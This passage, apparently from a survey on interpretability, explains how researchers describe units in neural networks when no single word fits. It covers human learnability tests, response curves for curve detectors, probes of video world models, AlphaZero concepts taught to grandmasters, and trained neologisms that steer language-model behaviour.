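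Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that understanding machines will require new words. They also set out the opposing view that people often extend their knowledge by combining existing words into longer descriptions, without coining new ones. On this view, a feature that no single word fits can be described with a longer phrase or sentence.

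Hewitt and colleagues largely concede that any concept may have a description in existing words, though it could be long and cumbersome. But they argue that people can't communicate well if they have to repeat such a description each time. Someone without the word "house" could still explain what a house is, but would struggle to talk about houseboats and courthouses. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far long descriptions hinder communication, and less about whether they exist.

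Another measurement by Lad and colleagues suggests that length does help. They calculated how similar each pair of neurons was, based on the modeled population's responses to the images that excite each neuron most. They then repeated the calculation with other representations of the neurons. The table shows how well each new set of similarities correlated with the original set.

| Representation of each neuron | V1 | V4 |
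|---|---|---|
| Its top images, encoded by a vision model | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Detailed captions of those images | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| The short description | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Population response to pictures made from the description | 0.25 | 0.49 |

In V1, turning the images into long captions caused relatively little loss, and most of the loss came when the language model condensed the captions into one short description. In V4, condensing them caused no loss by this measure. A longer description might therefore have preserved more about the V1 neurons. The comparison is indirect, though, because the captions describe individual photographs, and a collection of them wouldn't be usable as a label.

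Descriptions also need a length limit. A list of every photograph that activates a unit would be perfectly accurate for those photographs and useless for any other. Adding words is worthwhile only if it improves predictions of the unit's activity on new images. If each added clause improves them, the feature can be described but has no short name. If the predictions stop improving while they are still poor, either the writer has missed something or the unit has no single meaning.

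Whether a description works also depends on who or what reads it. "An arc with a radius of 60 pixels, turned 30 degrees clockwise" is ordinary English, and a person with a ruler and protractor could draw it. But an image generator or CLIP may ignore the numbers, and the phrase would then fail an automated test despite being correct. Such a failure is evidence about the limits of today's models, but only weak evidence that language can't describe the feature.

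Some of a feature's behavior may remain unexplained however long the description is. Hewitt and colleagues expect people to remain unable to reason about adversarial examples, and the curve detector's sudden jumps in activation look like a small case of this. But people can learn other unfamiliar concepts. Hewitt and colleagues cite Schut and colleagues (2023), who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players and had no term in chess, then taught them to four top grandmasters.

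### Telling a missing word from a missed one

People can learn to recognize a visual concept without being able to describe it. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) measured the two abilities separately in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*. They studied groups of images formed from the representations of SeLa and MoCo, two networks trained without labels. The same approach works for a single unit if the group consists of the images that activate it above some threshold.

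In the learning test, a participant sees ten images from the group and then chooses which of two new images belongs to it. In the description test, the participant reads a description instead of seeing the ten images. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time in both tests. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of the groups. Images in the "most mixed" groups were spread over the widest range of ImageNet categories.

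| Groups | Ten examples | Description by a person | Automatic caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories | 99.0 | 95.6 (category name) | – |
| SeLa, moderately mixed | 97.2 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| MoCo, most mixed | 89.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| SeLa, most mixed | 71.8 | 84.2 | 78.7 |

People could both learn and describe the moderately mixed groups, even though these match no single ImageNet category. For the most mixed MoCo groups, people learned something from examples that neither the human descriptions nor the automatic captions conveyed. The captions did better than the human descriptions, however, so at least part of the problem was how people wrote their descriptions.

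The last row shows the opposite pattern. Some of these groups contained blurry or grainy pictures, which is easier to recognize from the words "low quality photo" than from ten varied photographs. So a group can have a meaning even if people fail to learn it from examples. Each of these rows except ImageNet's covers only ten groups, so the exact differences matter less than the fact that they occurred in both directions.

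Laina and colleagues also made the learning test harder by taking the wrong image from the most similar group. Accuracy fell to between 55 and 75 percent. People had often learned enough to reject a random picture without learning what set the group apart from similar ones. A test of whether a word is missing should include such close comparisons, because without them a vague description will seem as good as the examples.

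Sometimes a suitable word exists but isn't among the labels a method can use. SeLa separated indoor volleyball from beach volleyball, which ImageNet's labels don't distinguish. A method restricted to those labels would call both groups "volleyball", but people could easily see the difference, and even the automatic captions reflected it.

For a unit that resists labeling, the combination of results suggests where the trouble lies:

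| People learn it from examples | Descriptions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A specialist or a second writer does much better | The explainer missed it |
| Yes | Only long descriptions work | No short name exists |
| Yes | Every description tried so far fails | Perhaps no words exist |
| No | A description works | The examples hid the feature |
| No | Every description tried so far fails | Several meanings, or a pattern people don't notice |

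The third of these explanations can never be certain, because another writer may succeed. The last needs further experiments. If the unit mixes several features, an SAE may separate them, as Gorton found for the neuron that responded to curves in two orientations. If each part then has a label that predicts its responses well, the original unit had no single meaning. If the unit responds to a pattern nobody has noticed, splitting it may not help, and researchers have to vary one property of an image at a time. With mixed3a:136, changing the difference in detail between the two sides produced a regular response, although the hummingbird, the microphone and the watermark had seemed unrelated.

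## What can identify a feature when words fail?

Drawings with a controlled difference in detail described neuron mixed3a:136 better than any everyday word, and they did much of what people want a label to do. A good label lets a person recognize the feature in a new input or predict how strongly the unit will respond, and sometimes it shows how to change what the model does. Graphs, physical quantities, worked examples and invented words can each do some of this, but they can also mislead, as labels can.

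### Response curves

"Curve" is a correct label for all ten curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1, so it doesn't distinguish them. Researchers can tell them apart by plotting a response curve for each unit. They make a series of images that differ in one measured property, such as the angle of an arc, and plot the unit's activation against that property. Neuroscientists do the same with living neurons and call the result a tuning curve.

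*Curve Detectors* started with natural images rotated to different angles. Each neuron's response peaked around its preferred angle, and another neuron's response began where it faded. But photographs aren't labeled with the angle and radius of every curve in them, so the researchers then used drawn curves. They plotted each neuron's activation as a heatmap, with angle on one axis and curvature on the other.

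When plotted by curvature and angle, the high activations form a triangle. A nearly straight arc excites the neuron only within a narrow range of angles, while a tightly bent one excites it over a wide range, because its pieces point in many more directions. A label such as "curve at about this angle" omits how the range of angles depends on curvature.

Drawings can also test rival labels. Since 3b:379 responds a little to straight edges, it might respond to any shape with an edge at the right angle. To test this, the researchers drew corners. A corner excited the neuron when one of its two sides lined up with the preferred curve, and most of all when the corner as a whole came closest to that curve. The strongest response rose with each step of rounding the corner, which supports the label "curve" over "anything at this angle".

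A person can use the heatmap in place of a label by measuring the arc in a new image and reading off the predicted activation. Correlating these predictions with the real activations over many photographs would score the heatmap the same way as a label. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes another kind of check, in which researchers worked out the network's method from its weights and used the method's main ideas to build curve neurons by hand. The handmade neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did across a range of radii and angles. Few labels have passed such a demanding test, although it covers only drawings.

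Response curves are also good for comparing units. The neurons in layer 3b leave two large gaps in the range of angles, and neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill them. Gorton ran the same drawings through SAE directions and found the missing curve detectors by plotting the directions' responses beside those of the neurons.

The main weakness of a response curve is that it covers only the properties somebody chose to vary. The curve detectors also respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve, like the marks around the rim of a clock. This response appeared in synthesized images, but a heatmap of angle and curvature cannot show it.

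A neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, shows how an accurate graph can suggest the wrong feature. On drawn curves, it looks like a detector for upward-facing arcs with a confusing extra response at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which the graph alone gave little reason to suspect. *Curve Detectors* concludes that the neuron is better thought of as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

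Response curves also take a lot of work, and someone needs a good guess about the feature before making the first drawing. The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. Even the finished graph describes only how the feature responds to inputs.

### Matching a unit to a simulator's record

For models that process video, a simulator can supply numbers that a photograph can't show, such as a speed of 3 meters per second. The program that draws a rolling ball also stores the ball's position, speed and direction in every frame, and a researcher can compare these with a unit's activation.

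Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, did this with two models trained on video with parts hidden. VideoMAE-v2 learned to fill in the missing pixels, while V-JEPA 2 learned to predict internal representations of the missing parts. The 392 test videos each last two thirds of a second and show a single ball rolling in a straight line, filmed from above. They cover eight directions and seven speeds, with seven starting positions for each combination. Since every direction occurs at every speed, a unit that responds to speed can't be mistaken for one that responds to direction.

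For each unit in some layers of V-JEPA 2, the team fitted the formula

activation = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

where θ is the ball's direction of motion and the three β values are constants. Suppose they are 5, 3 and 4. The predicted activation is then 8 at 0°, 9 at 90°, 2 at 180° and 1 at 270°, with a peak of 10 at about 53°. The unit's description is "prefers motion at 53°", along with the rest of the curve. To score the formula, the team fitted it on some videos and measured how much of the variation in activation it explained on the others.

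About a third of the way through the network, most units were strongly tuned to direction, and their preferred directions covered the whole circle. This is good evidence that the units respond to direction, at least for a lone ball. But the eight directions tested were 45° apart, so a unit with a narrow peak between two of them would look almost inactive.

The team also did the reverse, using a whole layer to recover the ball's motion. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, fitted to match a known quantity. Probes explained 97 percent of the variation in the ball's direction. This shows that the layer contains the information, but it doesn't identify any unit, because a probe can combine small contributions from hundreds of them.

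Knowing a unit's preferred direction was little help in changing the model. Joseph and colleagues tried to edit the activations so that probes would read a chosen direction of motion. When they edited along one probe's direction, the reading was still off by more than 80° on average, compared with 90° for a random guess. When they edited along all the independent probe directions they had found in the layer, the error fell below half a degree. Information about the direction of motion was spread over roughly 40 to 50 of these probe directions, so changing any one left most of it in place. Even the successful edit changed only what the probes read, and the researchers did not produce a video in which the ball rolled a different way.

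The results were also weaker in more crowded scenes. In CLEVRER, a collection of simulated videos in which several objects move, probes for a single object's velocity explained, on average, at most about a fifth of the variation.

### When the recorded variable is the wrong one

Two quantities can rise and fall together in a simulator, just as dogs and grass can in photographs. Joseph and colleagues made a second set of 280 videos to study acceleration, in which a ball starts at rest and a constant force pushes it. Doubling the acceleration therefore doubles the ball's speed at any given moment, so a probe could get a high score for acceleration by reading the ball's average speed. The researchers found that acceleration was readable in early layers and concluded that the model doesn't need to compute velocity first. The videos don't seem to rule out the simpler explanation that the probe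 picked up speed. Varying the ball's starting speed separately from the force would help to settle the question.

The simulator's data may also lack the right quantity. Suppose a unit responds to the time left before the ball reaches the edge of the picture. A ball 4 meters from the edge moving at 2 meters per second has 2 seconds left, and so does a ball 2 meters away moving at 1 meter per second. If the simulator stores only position and velocity, the unit will correlate moderately with both, and a researcher who picks the better match will call it a position unit. As with the label "crosswalk" for horizontal lines, nothing signals that the right label was missing, though here the labels are quantities. With a simulator, however, anyone who thinks of the missing quantity can usually calculate it from the stored ones.

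Contact between objects is a harder case than smooth motion, and the rolling-ball study did not test it. The closest evidence comes from *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which fits SAEs to a model that controls a robot arm. Some of the resulting units track the closing of the gripper, for example around a black bowl. The paper reports that many units keep the same meaning in episodes not used to fit the SAE.

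Another approach is to train the model so that its units are easier to match. *DSReg* (2026) aims to train a world model, a model of how an environment changes, in which each unit corresponds to one physical factor. In one experiment, the researchers scrambled the true factors with a random rotation, as Bau and colleagues had done with AlexNet's neurons, and the method had to recover the individual factors. If the factors stay mixed, changing one unit changes several physical properties at once. *DSReg* did better than a comparison method, LeJEPA, on all six tests that used only a few units at a time, including edits to a picture. The two methods did about equally well on tests that used all the units together, because mixing the factors loses no information.

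*LpWM* (2026) trains a world model with sparse activations and finds that the set of active units indicates the kind of dynamics under way, while how active they are tracks the continuous state within those dynamics. A list of separate labels for the units would not capture this. When a robot pushes a block, for instance, one set of units might be active during contact and another otherwise. Correlating each unit with the block's position over the whole recording would then give a weak result, because the unit tracks position only part of the time.

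### Teaching by example

People can learn to recognize a category from examples even if nobody can describe it, as Laina and colleagues found with groups of images. The most ambitious test of this idea used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

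Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that lead AlphaZero to prefer one plan over another. From the same starting position, they took the continuation it preferred and several worse ones. They then searched for a direction v that uses few neurons and satisfies

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

at each step t, where zₜ⁺ is the layer's activations in the preferred continuation and zₜ⁻ is its activations in a worse one. In other words, the direction has to be at least as active throughout the good plan as in the alternatives. Other positions that satisfy the same condition serve as examples of the concept.

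Most directions found this way were of no use. To filter them, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero, which at first agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the concept's positions. They trained the early version on some examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that could be reconstructed better from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1 percent of the remainder, which would leave 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

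Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They first attempted a set of puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new ones. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

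| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but it is less certain than reported.

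It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's moves may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less open to this effect. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions could have tested this. The researchers ran this control on the student network, which learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random positions. With only four human participants, they couldn't easily do the same with people.

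One puzzle shows why Schut and colleagues used examples. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that weakness, White would be losing. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and that it may be unclear what its examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

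Examples can help people apply a concept even when its description is too vague to be useful. The learning test that Laina and colleagues used would give an equivalent score for an image unit, provided it included images that nearly fit the concept and images that activate the unit less than the strongest examples do. As a control, a second group could study examples of another unit.

Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. People could study an image unit in a similar way by editing a picture and watching the unit's activation change, much as MAIA does.

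### Inventing a word

Example images take time to study and don't fit in a sentence, but an invented term can stand for them. "High-low frequency detector" is one such term. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* defines it precisely with example images and response curves, so researchers can now use the term without reproducing the images and curves.

Hewitt and colleagues also argue that a new word discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as a human one. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that followed the sentiment of a text fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". A label such as sentiment_M, with M for machine, would remind readers that the neuron probably differs from human judgments of sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A useful word has to be general enough to come up often and specific enough to be informative.

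They propose teaching new words to the model as well. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Their method has three steps:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary, with an embedding of its own.
2. Put the word into ordinary requests, each paired with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust only the new embedding until the word makes the first kind of response more likely.

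The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent. In an early trial, the researchers had the language model Gemma rate its own responses and trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-rated ones. They then used the new word in place of "good" in their requests. Gemma rated its responses 3.8 out of 5 on average when they asked for "extremely" good ones, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones, although it had never trained on the negated form. One request for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good produced a refusal. Refusals were often among the responses Gemma rated lowest, so this one gave a small clue to what the rating means.

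Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts, such as flattery and one-sentence answers. They also asked the model what each new word meant. A second model condensed its answers to a questionnaire into a description, and the researchers put this description into requests in place of the word. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is

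(result − ordinary behavior) / (training examples − ordinary behavior)

so 100 percent means that the responses show the concept as strongly as the training examples do. Ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples for one-sentence answers averaged 1.2, so a score of 98 percent corresponds to about two sentences.

| Concept | New word | Description | First synonym offered |
|---|---|---|---|
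| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions often worked nearly as well as the words themselves, while single synonyms usually didn't. In one exception, the word made the model use "like" about as often as in the training examples, but the description produced only a third of the effect. A model can therefore respond to a concept correctly without describing it well.

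A description can also pass this test and still mislead a person. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the one-sentence word. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences. The same request to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes the models' answers shorter, but no person would guess that it means "short". Plug-in evaluation measures whether a description works on a model, so a separate test is needed to show whether people understand it.

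These experiments also provide little evidence about nameless features, because the researchers already had English descriptions of all seven concepts and used them to write the training examples. A harder concept in the same study was closer to a nameless feature. It required responses to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define this property but can't easily judge it by reading, and the new word gave them some control over it. Requests with the word succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the model received five examples instead.

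*Concept Tokens* (2026) trains new words from written definitions instead of pairs of responses. Using its word for hallucination (inventing false information) made the model hallucinate more, and negating the word made it hallucinate less. For another concept, a language-teaching technique, putting all the definitions in the request could have a stronger effect than using the trained word, but it often made the model fail to follow its other instructions.

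All of these words belong to language models. To name an image unit this way, researchers could train a new word in a multimodal model on pictures that do and don't activate the unit. They could then score the word as they would any other label, by its correlation with the unit's activations over a whole probing dataset. But a high score would show only that the model had learned the word, and people might still understand it differently. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) offers a way to check. It pairs an unfamiliar object with a made-up word, alters the object's image to different degrees, and tests whether models and people still apply the word. For an image unit, researchers could also measure the unit's activation on each altered picture, which would show whether the model or the people had misjudged where the word stops applying.
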